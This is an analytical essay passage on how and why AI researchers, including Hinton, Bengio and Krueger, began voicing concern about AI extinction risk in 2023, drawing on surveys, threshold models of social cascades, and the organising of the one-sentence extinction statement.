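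The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in every hundred change their answer. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on which of the extinction questions they saw. In 2024, 51% did so across all three questions. Respondents still disagreed widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above.

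Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more than their estimates of the risk. In 2022, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can more comfortably stay silent if she doesn't expect it in her lifetime. Shorter timelines may therefore have lowered some people's threshold for speaking in 2023, even though their estimate of the risk hadn't changed and regardless of whether a laureate had spoken.

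### Can anyone trust the 5%?

Critics think AI Impacts got alarming numbers because of how it asked its questions and what kind of people replied. Several explained their reasoning in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents also had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer given on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair objection to the "extremely bad" question, which contains the assumption, but the extinction questions don't contain it and their medians were no lower.

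Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey, complaining that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. In the table, however, estimates were higher when the question named a cause. Researchers whom AI Impacts asked about extinction from loss of control gave a median of 10%, while a separate group asked about extinction from AI for any reason gave 5%. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, which supports the critics' broader point that the wording affects the numbers.

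Grace and her co-authors themselves cite a more worrying example. In a 2023 study by Karger and others, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and her co-authors reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training, and that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further examples seem unlikely to lower their estimates radically. This isn't very reassuring, because people who already find the risk alarming are more likely to think about it a lot.

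Other surveys have produced lower figures too. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and others found a median of 2% on a similar but not identical question. The difference between 2% and 5% is not a sound basis for conclusions. The repeated questions are more useful, because any bias in their wording should affect each year's answers in roughly the same way.

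About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field was. AI Impacts has also received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Some recipients may have declined to take the survey for this reason.

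AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers these points. Surveys with very large invitation lists tend to get response rates of around 10%, so 15% is not unusual. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. The team also calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

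None of this shows what the other 85% think. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do extra work, and she suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. If she is right, the survey is a worse measure of the field's considered judgment, but it may be better at detecting withheld concern, because junior researchers have the most to lose by speaking and are therefore the most likely to be holding something back.

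Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably missing from the AI Impacts sample for a different reason. By 2024 these companies were publishing less at the venues where AI Impacts got its names, so the sample is weakest for the employees whose silence would matter most.

AI Impacts' best answer to the charge of selection bias is its analysis of respondents with little interest in the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had discussed it a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

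This makes the survey more credible but weakens the case for latent concern. AI Impacts illustrated the answer "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this." A researcher who gives that answer and then writes 5% has produced a number because the survey asked for one, and has not been hiding a fear from her colleagues. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". A cascade in 2023 could have formed only among researchers who had thought about extinction enough to worry, rated the risk high and kept quiet. There were certainly fewer of them than of respondents who wrote 5%, and the surveys don't show how many.

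Even researchers who took extinction risk seriously may have worried more about other risks. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with the wrong goals. A researcher could share these priorities and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. But someone who worries much more about deepfakes than about extinction gains little by voicing the lesser worry, and might not do so even once it has become quite safe.

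### Did they know about one another?

Worried researchers learn little from a list of signatures if they already know how many colleagues share their worry. Pluralistic ignorance exists only if they also underestimate that number. The way to test this is to ask people what they think and what they expect others to think, then compare the answers.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced chatbots. Of those surveyed, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and would have accepted a milder statement, so the share concerned about very bad outcomes in general was probably higher than 36%. The share concerned about extinction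 was probably lower, because a nuclear war could kill billions of people and leave survivors.

Of the respondents, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, should be an important concern for their field, and 57% agreed that recent research had brought it significantly closer. They also guessed how their peers would answer these two questions, and their guesses split in much the same way as their answers. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community had "a good sense" that the issue was controversial.

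That is evidence against the strongest form of pluralistic ignorance, since language researchers who took general AI seriously in 2022 did not, on average, think they were almost alone. Hendrycks's remark about "a handful of doomers" could still be right, because a researcher might know that half her colleagues think general AI matters without knowing how many think it could kill everyone. At conferences, she would be more likely to hear arguments about general AI than to hear anyone give a probability of extinction.

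In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Almost 11% said "almost entirely" and another 44% said "to a large extent", while 16% thought misunderstanding played little or no part. Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have been thinking of the general public. That seems likely, but a junior researcher can't count on her colleagues to make an exception for her. If more than half of them associate worry about AI with not understanding it, she has good reason to fear that seeming worried could hurt her reputation.

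Researchers could express some of the same concern more safely by supporting work on AI safety. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The question defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost nobody could object to. A researcher who feared extinction could therefore work on robustness for years, with her department's approval, without mentioning extinction. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the corresponding figure was 47%, so support for safety work seems to have grown well before Hinton resigned, though the two surveys were not identical.

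### Fear and indifference

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had worried about extinction for years before 2023, has said that the topic was taboo and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has spoken of a fear of ridicule. But Krueger also remembers that many of his colleagues seemed uninterested.

Krueger's memories of a taboo and of indifference may describe different people, but his memory of indifference deserves more weight because it is less convenient for him. Anyone with an unpopular view has a reason to believe that others secretly share it, so we would expect him to describe a taboo whether or not it was strong. Some colleagues who seemed indifferent might have changed the subject because it frightened them. But Krueger was openly worried, which made him one of the safest people to confide in. If colleagues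 seemed bored even with him, many of them probably were.

An outsider in 2022 would have found it difficult to tell whether AI researchers were afraid to voice concern or weren't concerned, because they would have been quiet in either case. Researchers who were afraid should react quite differently from those who were indifferent when someone famous speaks out.

Suppose two assistant professors have never mentioned extinction at work when Hinton's warning appears on the front page of the New York Times. Ana has believed for years that the risk of extinction from AI is about 15%, but she is afraid of what her tenure committee would think. Ben works on medical images and has barely thought about the risk. He would write 5% in a survey because it sounds reasonable.

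Hinton's warning gives Ana some assurance that people won't take her for a crank. She needs no new argument, so she can act within days. When she speaks, she will probably say that she has been concerned for a long time, and her private estimate stays at 15%. Ben feels no relief, because nothing was stopping him from speaking. The warning can affect him only by making him curious. He might read about the subject for a few months, raise his estimate to 10% and then sign something, or he might return to his work on images.

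If most researchers who were silent before 2023 were like Ana, many people with old, unspoken worries should have spoken up soon after the warnings, while private estimates hardly changed. If most were like Ben, private estimates should have risen first, and statements should have come more slowly. The stable estimates of 2022 and 2023 fit Ana's case, but they would look the same if nearly everyone were like Ben and had gone back to work. Telling these cases apart would require following the same people over time, or finding emails, talks or conversations from before 2023 in which the later speakers had already expressed concern.

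The risk to Ana also depends on what she says. She might lose little by telling colleagues over lunch that she gives extinction a 15% chance. She risks more by telling them that her own subfield should slow down, since that threatens their work as well as her reputation. The taboo Krueger described could have been weak against giving a probability and strong against calling for a slowdown. Hinton's warning would be more useful to her for giving a probability, because he had not asked for a halt himself.

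A researcher might also have said nothing because she had never come across the argument in a form she could assess. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which underlies Hinton's story about the robots. The experts least concerned about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with such concepts.

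Of the experts Field surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, and people in many fields commonly hold that a risk deserves concern, though probably less than it gets from those who currently worry about it. Researchers who think this way about AI are not holding back alarm that a famous person's warning could prompt them to voice.

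Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to read about it, so the link between unfamiliarity and calm could run in either direction. A small sample from 2025 is also weak evidence about what researchers knew in 2022, although it would be surprising if they had known more about these ideas before newspapers covered the subject. An expert who had never encountered the argument couldn't have used Hinton as cover for a view she didn't yet hold, but she could have learned the argument from him.

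## Were Hinton and Bengio low-threshold first movers?

The emeritus professor who signs the sheet first has probably worried about extinction for years. He signs because someone has finally given him a sheet to sign, not because his views have changed.

Hinton and Bengio resemble low-threshold first movers in some ways. But other people had been warning about extinction long before 2023, and until that winter both men had publicly said that machines were nowhere near taking over.

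### The people who warned earlier

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. As they described it, people would be deploying something more intelligent than those who wrote its objectives, and might be unable to predict or undo what it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote about the danger from the early 2000s, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A few months before the book came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article on the subject with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

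Sceptics could easily reply that most of these people didn't build AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made the point in its headline. Hawking claimed no inside knowledge. The Future of Life Institute records that when someone asked him online whether he was talking about current machine learning or about preparing early for the distant future, he answered "The latter" and added that AI researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take.

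The reply didn't work against Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's main textbook, who had been talking about loss of control since a conference panel in 2013. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, Russell liked to tell AI researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared in 1933 that getting power from atoms was "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. So worried researchers could already point to an eminent colleague ten years before Hinton left Google.

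David Krueger, who entered deep learning at about that time, recalls that this didn't help much because the people around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", short for good old-fashioned AI, the approaches that machine learning had displaced. Hinton later used the same label in his University of Edinburgh interview, where he blamed "good old fashioned AI people" for the claim that language models understand nothing. Apparently each camp could discount the other's statements about the danger because of who made them.

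To use the earlier example with nine researchers, Russell may have had a weight of 3 among people who worked on logic and planning, and close to 0 among people who trained neural networks. But Krueger's explanation can't be complete, because Bengio read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and accepted much of the argument but didn't think it was urgent.

All three laureates had signed an open letter about AI safety in 2015, according to the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015). The letter came out of a closed meeting in Puerto Rico between AI researchers and people who worried about AI. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which a researcher could support without believing that anyone was in danger.

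Whether Hinton and Bengio were first therefore depends on the group. They were the first people of their rank in deep learning to warn about extinction. Others, including computer scientists, had warned about it earlier, and within deep learning Krueger was openly worried as a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory. By 2023, deep learning had produced ChatGPT and was the part of AI that most newcomers wanted to join.

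Bengio spoke out first. TIME originally reported that he had done so in May 2023, then corrected the date to March, some weeks before Hinton's departure. Bengio told the magazine that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". If that is right, Hinton wasn't following Bengio, and the two are a poor example of a cascade.

### What Bengio used to say

In January 2016 Bengio was reassuring about the risks of AI. Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him about Elon Musk's fear that researchers might "unleash the demon". Bengio replied that progress came from many years of small steps, and that machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He also rejected the idea that a system might start improving itself and slip out of control. He said that machine learning was slow and painstaking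 and needed millions of examples, and that his algorithms were nothing like self-programming viruses.

Bengio didn't dismiss the question, though. When Knight suggested that it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely", and named military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses as bigger worries than a takeover. V_V (2016) counted him among the public sceptics in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online post about the interview. Krueger commented on the post that he had discussed the matter with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue", as had LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known sceptic. Krueger later recalled that Bengio went from thinking the worry was nonsense to thinking that it was valid and that a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing.

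Two years later, in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked Bengio when machines would match human intelligence. Bengio borrowed LeCun's metaphor of researchers climbing a hill and seeing more hills behind it as they near the top. Since nobody knows how many hills there are, he thought it useless to guess a date, though he said it wouldn't be "in the next few years".

Bengio returned to the image of the hills in 2023. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary sceptic objects that there is always another mountain behind the one you are climbing. "Very true", Bengio answers, but he points out that companies are spending billions of dollars on the open problems and asks what happens if the work succeeds within a few years. In 2018, he had declined to guess because he didn't know how many hills were left. He still didn't know in 2023, but he now saw that uncertainty as a reason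 to be careful.

### How he changed his mind

In an August 2023 essay, Bengio described how his views had changed. His account begins with Russell's book, *Human Compatible*. He wrote that he understood its argument intellectually but hadn't "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. At the time, he still believed that AI research was good on balance and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

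He had reasons for this. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed too poorly to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that if human-level AI was that distant, it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

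When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He thought such systems had essentially mastered language and were passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and he hadn't expected either.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at what Bengio calls system 2, meaning deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. He had thought deep learning lacked this ability and had written papers arguing that it needed new ingredients to get it. Yet OpenAI had probably made no fundamental changes and had just used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also been working for over two years on his own method, which might close the rest of the gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20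 years, with 90% confidence.

Then he signed the pause letter. His first stated reason is that bad actors might exploit what language models have learned about people and society, since anyone could easily turn a harmless system to malicious ends. He also mentions loss of control. But he describes the letter before he says that he began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If the essay follows the order of events, his strongest reason for fearing extinction came after his first signature.

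The 2016 and 2018 interviews support most of Bengio's account, which is worth checking because people tidy up the story of how they changed their minds. They show him holding the views he says he held, for the reasons he says he had. If anything, he is too hard on himself. His essay says he was "looking the other way" from misuse, but in 2016 he told Knight that misuse worried him more than a takeover did. His exact numbers are less reliable. The *FAQ* gives his old forecast as 20 to 100 years and his confidence in the new one as 95%, figures that probably reflect a strong impression more than a calculation.

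### Why the date matters so much

A person can become alarmed by changing only his view of when superhuman machines will arrive. The *FAQ* has a formula that makes this easy to see. Bengio multiplies the chances of several events:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A means that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. B means that someone then deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic, and C means that someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D means that existing defences protect us anyway. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Catastrophe here includes severe damage to democracy and human rights, so the result is not a probability of extinction.

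Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody puts B and C at 50% each and D at 60%. The bracket comes to 75%, and our defences have a 40% chance of failing. If he gives A a 5% chance, the risk over the decade is 1.5%. If he then raises A to 50% after a winter of using ChatGPT, the risk rises tenfold to 15%, although he hasn't changed his mind about human nature, misalignment or our defences. Bengio's case is less simple because he also learned more about misalignment, but his forecast changed first.

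### Hinton's new argument and his old one

Hinton was relaxed about the danger for even longer. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that when he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the film's murderous AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. It adds that he thought his project might succeed a century in the future, after his death. On The New Yorker's radio programme, Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

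His colleagues were relaxed as well. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when superintelligence would arrive. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that 80 replied and that 74 of them (92.5%) put it beyond the foreseeable horizon. Hinton was one of 44 respondents who chose to identify themselves. Dafoe and Russell wrote their article in reply to the MIT Technology Review article.

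By May 2023 Hinton had dropped his estimate of 30 to 50 years or more. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune. MIT Sloan reported from his conference talk that week that he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain. He changed his mind partly because of the argument that identical digital copies can share what they learn.

Bengio, who heard Hinton make this argument in a talk in Cambridge that May, notes that people transmit about 39 bits per second when they speak. A large model might have a trillion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, a person speaking at that rate would need about 13,000 years to read them aloud, whereas two copies of the model in a data centre can exchange them in minutes. So if engineers ever match the brain's way of learning, this advantage in communication will take their machines beyond the human level.

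Hinton was also impressed by what chatbots could do. When Fox News asked him for an interview, he replied, "Fox News is an oxy moron." For fun, he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It explained the plain meaning, and when he pointed out the space before "moron", it replied that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. According to Rothman, Hinton was astonished, and the more he used ChatGPT, the more uneasy he became. Any colleague with internet access could have run the same test.

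But Hinton already had some of these worries by 2015. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom that year describes a conference at the Royal Society in London where Hinton gave the keynote. Bostrom complained there that people thought controlling AI was either probably hopeless or easy, and that both camps had an excuse to do nothing. Hinton later told him that AI would come "No sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked if he meant that it wouldn't be a cause for good, Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

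The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can do it because of biological hardwiring, but otherwise there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

In 2015 Hinton already believed that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones, the premise that makes superhuman AI frightening, but he saw no reason to think such AI would arrive soon. It is hard to call this a latent concern, because he stated it to a reporter from a national magazine in a room full of his peers, and he seems to have suffered no consequences. The remark also seems to have had little effect. It was easy to forget because he had just said that the problem was 55 years away and that he intended to carry on with his research.

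### What it cost them

Hinton had little to lose by 2023. He was retiring, he had a Turing Award, and ten years earlier he had bought an island in Lake Huron after selling his company to Google. He wasn't giving up much of a research career either. He told MIT Technology Review that he was "getting too old to do technical work that requires remembering lots of details".

Hinton was used to disapproval. When he was a graduate student in Edinburgh, nearly everyone told him that neural networks were a waste of time, and most of his meetings with his supervisor were shouting matches. He would promise to switch to a respectable approach if he couldn't make his own work within six months, then ask for another six. In a University of Edinburgh interview, he said he survived only because his father and his supervisor both belonged to the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to throw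 him out. After being told for decades that he was wrong, and then winning his field's highest prize for the work, he probably wasn't very afraid of being told so again.

Bengio was 59 and still had a laboratory, students and an institute to run, so he was more exposed than Hinton. But he had tenure at the University of Montreal, where he had taught for three decades, and he would not be criticising his employer's products. He told TIME that he had stayed in academia because "I want to be free in what I do". He could sign an open letter with little risk to his job, whereas ethics researchers at Google had lost theirs after criticising language models.

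The difficulty Bengio writes about most is psychological. Accepting the danger meant asking whether racing to bring AI up to human level was compatible with his values. He told TIME it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". His grandchild was 20 months old when he wrote the essay, and on some days he wished he could brush these thoughts away. Hinton's months of bad sleep suggest he found it hard too.

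Bengio's pain was real, but it affected his willingness to speak differently than fear for his reputation would have. A researcher can protect her reputation by keeping quiet, whereas Bengio was pained by the belief that his work might be dangerous, and he would have felt that whether or not he signed anything. The pain could have made him slow to accept the argument in 2019, but it gave him no reason to hide his view once he had accepted it. If anything, it would have pushed him to speak, since warning people is one way of making up for having helped to build the technology.

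Bengio suggests that the same discomfort may explain why other AI researchers dismiss the risk, because people look for reassuring arguments when the alternative is that their life's work is harmful. This is plausible, but it is a risky argument to rely on, since anyone can use it against any colleague who isn't alarmed. Bengio adds that his own thinking is probably biased too. If he is right about these colleagues, a warning from a laureate like Hinton would do little to make them more willing to speak, because the thought of having done harm holds them back and would remain just as unpleasant.

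### Converts can start cascades too

Bengio had no urgent concern to voice in 2019, so we can't infer his threshold from his silence then. A better test is how long he waited to speak once he had one. He became impressed with ChatGPT around the start of 2023, saw GPT-4 in mid-March and signed the pause letter about two weeks later. Hinton seems to have taken a few months, partly because he waited until he had left Google. Neither man waited for other leaders of deep learning to speak first. Like the emeritus professor, both had low thresholds, but they had come to their beliefs only recently.

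In Granovetter's model, it makes no difference how long a speaker has been worried. A postdoc who will speak once visible support reaches 3 does so when a speaker of weight 3 comes forward, whether that speaker has worried for twenty years or twenty days. But she may learn something different from a speaker who has worried for years than from one who started recently.

If an eminent professor reveals that he has been worried since 2005, his colleagues learn that someone can work beside them for years and hide such a fear. They may then wonder who else is hiding one, which helps counter pluralistic ignorance. Hinton and Bengio had recently changed their minds and hadn't been hiding a fear of imminent extinction, so their statements in 2023 were no evidence that anyone else had been.

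A convert is more persuasive, though, because he knew the reassuring arguments and had made them himself before something changed his mind. His conversion also gives others better social cover, of the kind Bursztyn and colleagues studied. A researcher who spoke up in May 2023 could say that recent events had changed her mind as they had changed Hinton's, and her colleagues would believe her even if she had been worried since graduate school.

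Converts can also help researchers who once publicly dismissed the risk. Suppose an assistant professor wrote online in 2020 that only cranks worry about extinction, and has since come to worry about it. If she speaks up, she risks looking like a crank, and she also has to admit publicly that she was wrong about her own subject. The example of an emeritus professor who was right all along doesn't help her much. Bengio's example can help more, because he had made the same mistake in front of a much larger audience and acknowledged it, answering one of the sceptic's questions in his *FAQ* with "I used to think exactly like this".

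## Who spoke up next, and how were they brought in?

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after the news of Hinton's resignation, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction, together with the names of more than 350 people who had signed it. Each signatory had chosen to sign, but the center had settled the wording and shown it to a few famous people first.

### A student of both men

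The idea for the statement seems to have come from David Krueger, who had worried about extinction since before he was a researcher. He later told Canadian members of parliament that he "initiated" it. When the statement came out, KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* described him as an academic who "helped push for the letter" and credited Hendrycks's center with organising it. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the statement and the center did most of the organising.

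Krueger told the members of parliament that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Hinton's online lectures. He realised that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades, and went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Although both pioneers taught him, he started worrying about ten years before they did and didn't need them to speak first.

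He may have needed them for the statement to succeed. If he had circulated the same sentence as a doctoral student, he would probably have collected few famous names. Krueger called 2023 a "watershed moment", but he didn't say whether he had the idea before or after Hinton left Google. Knowing this would help show whether the resignation prompted the statement or only made it easier to find signers.

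Krueger told KSL that people used to mock him for his concerns. He said other scientists hesitate to speak up because they don't want to seem to suggest that AI is conscious or "doing something magic". He thinks AI could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals. A computer scientist who mentions extinction may therefore lose standing for a belief she doesn't hold. She risks less with a statement that doesn't say how extinction would happen, because it gives her colleagues less to misread.

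### Twenty-two words

The center wanted to make researchers feel more able to speak by reducing the risk to their reputations. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble, which discussed common knowledge and the difficulty of voicing concern, was more than twice as long as the statement. The center's announcement on an online forum, *Statement on AI Extinction*, says the center hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

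Meyer (2023) remarked in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the statement was short enough to quote whole. It doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it. Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message.

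Because the extinction statement proposed no policy, it drew signatories who could not have agreed on one. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed it. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, reports that both had refused to sign the pause letter. Hassabis thought a six-month halt would be useless without China. He feared that a long one would make things worse, because computer chips would keep improving and a programmer in a garage might have the power of a data centre when it ended. Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban the development of frontier AI outright.

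Hinton's influence on their decisions to sign is hard to isolate. He left Google between the pause letter in March and the extinction statement in May, but the statement also dropped the letter's call for a moratorium. Either change could explain why someone signed only the statement. For Hassabis, the wording is the more likely reason, since he had objected to the moratorium itself. It may also be why Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed in May, since the company's leaders had rejected the pause.

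### Hinton first, then the laboratories

In Granovetter's model of crowd behaviour, somebody has to break the first window while everyone else watches. An organiser can spare people this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together. Suppose ten researchers would each speak about extinction only if at least five others did. Without an organiser, all ten stay silent because none of them will go first. In a joint statement, each appears beside nine others. The organiser only has to convince each of them that enough others will sign.

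According to Roose, the center first shared the statement with a few high-profile AI experts, including Hinton. It then reached several major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact before publishing the list.

By the following day, the Center for AI Safety's list included at least 33 people from Google DeepMind, 15 employees of OpenAI and 10 people from Anthropic. The chief executives of all three companies had also signed, so their employees took little risk with their jobs by signing, regardless of what Hinton had done.

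Researchers at Meta had read the same news about Hinton as those at other companies, but Meta's leaders didn't sign. The prominent names in the Center for AI Safety's 2024 version of the list include only one person from Meta, the research scientist Felix Juefei Xu. There would probably be more if the example of two laureates had been enough to persuade worried employees to sign. Meta may simply have employed fewer worried people, or the organisers may have asked fewer of them. But the pattern suggests that their managers' views mattered a great deal to people inside companies.

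The assistant professors are better evidence that junior people could now speak. More than 20 of them appear among the AI scientists on the list of 31 May, and most people of that rank don't yet have tenure. Three of them, He He, Mengye Ren and Tim Rudner, worked at New York University and signed the statement about extinction even though LeCun, the most famous AI researcher there, thought such warnings overblown. But the group also includes Krueger, who had been giving such warnings for years, and it would take some research to find out how many of the others had.

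Six more AI scientists from Hinton's university spoke up. In Granovetter's terms, they may have given his warning extra weight because they knew him. Or Toronto, where deep learning had some of its earliest successes, may just have had more people who understood how quickly it was improving.

After the release, one reader of the center's announcement complained that new signatures were appearing too slowly. He argued that the list should help people who had been quiet about the risk find one another, and that many academics would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own institution, since few of them were likely to collaborate with Hinton, Russell or Hassabis. He wanted the list to give them an ally, which is what had helped Asch's students. Someone helping the organisers replied that a team was verifying and publishing names as quickly as it could.

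### "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei"

One of the invitations has become public. In late May, Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, received an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that it came from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which was helping the Center for AI Safety find signers. The email included the 22-word statement as an attachment and said it was essential "to also mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

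Brena saw the names in the subject line before he saw the text. Whoever wrote the subject line evidently expected the names to make people more willing to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the only one of them who is neither a laureate nor a retired professor. His name may have been there to show that the industry was also supportive.

The institute had reason to expect Brena to accept, since he had signed its pause letter two months earlier, as Bengio had. But Brena had signed that letter because he was worried about job losses and about companies taking people's data without consent. He considered the idea of AI wiping out humanity "anthropomorphic" and without much basis in science, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. After some thought, he felt that "something was off about this one" and declined the invitation.

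Brena didn't agree with the statement and, being retired, had little to fear, so the signatories' names made no difference to him. Like Ben, the assistant professor with the medical images, he might have changed his mind after hearing an argument, but the statement doesn't contain one.

We can't tell from a single refusal how well the invitations worked overall. Some of the 350 may have signed because of a subject line like this one, and they would have had little reason to tell a journalist. Personal requests from the pioneers could also fail. Bengio had asked Richard Sutton, another leading Canadian AI researcher, to sign the pause letter, and Sutton refused.

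Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that the institute had contacted some people in its network because the statement reflected a goal it shared with the center. This was an efficient way to find signatories, but it meant that some of the invitations went to people who, like Brena, had already signed a public letter about AI. Bengio told Brownell that he was not affiliated with either organisation, but the organisers could still use his name to recruit. A researcher who answered such an email was therefore responding to both Bengio's reputation and the organisers' effort.

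### Who had spoken before?

Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had expressed their concerns only in private. He used the same image with KSL, saying that people at leading universities had been "silently speaking among each other".

If academics were already discussing the risk with one another, they knew they weren't alone, but they might have underestimated how many other small groups were doing the same. A list with hundreds of names would correct that mistake, even for someone whose closest colleagues had agreed with her for years.

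Many of the signers had already made their concerns about AI public, so their signatures can't count as follow-on statements. They included Yudkowsky, Russell and Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar of DeepMind had already signed the pause letter, and Horvitz of Microsoft had signed the second open letter that spring.

People who were certainly speaking for the first time are harder to find. A reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, the same announcement on another forum, was pleased to see three people who had not been "super vocal" about the issue: the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate writer Bill McKibben, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. But according to KSL, McKibben had warned about AI and related technologies in a book two decades earlier.

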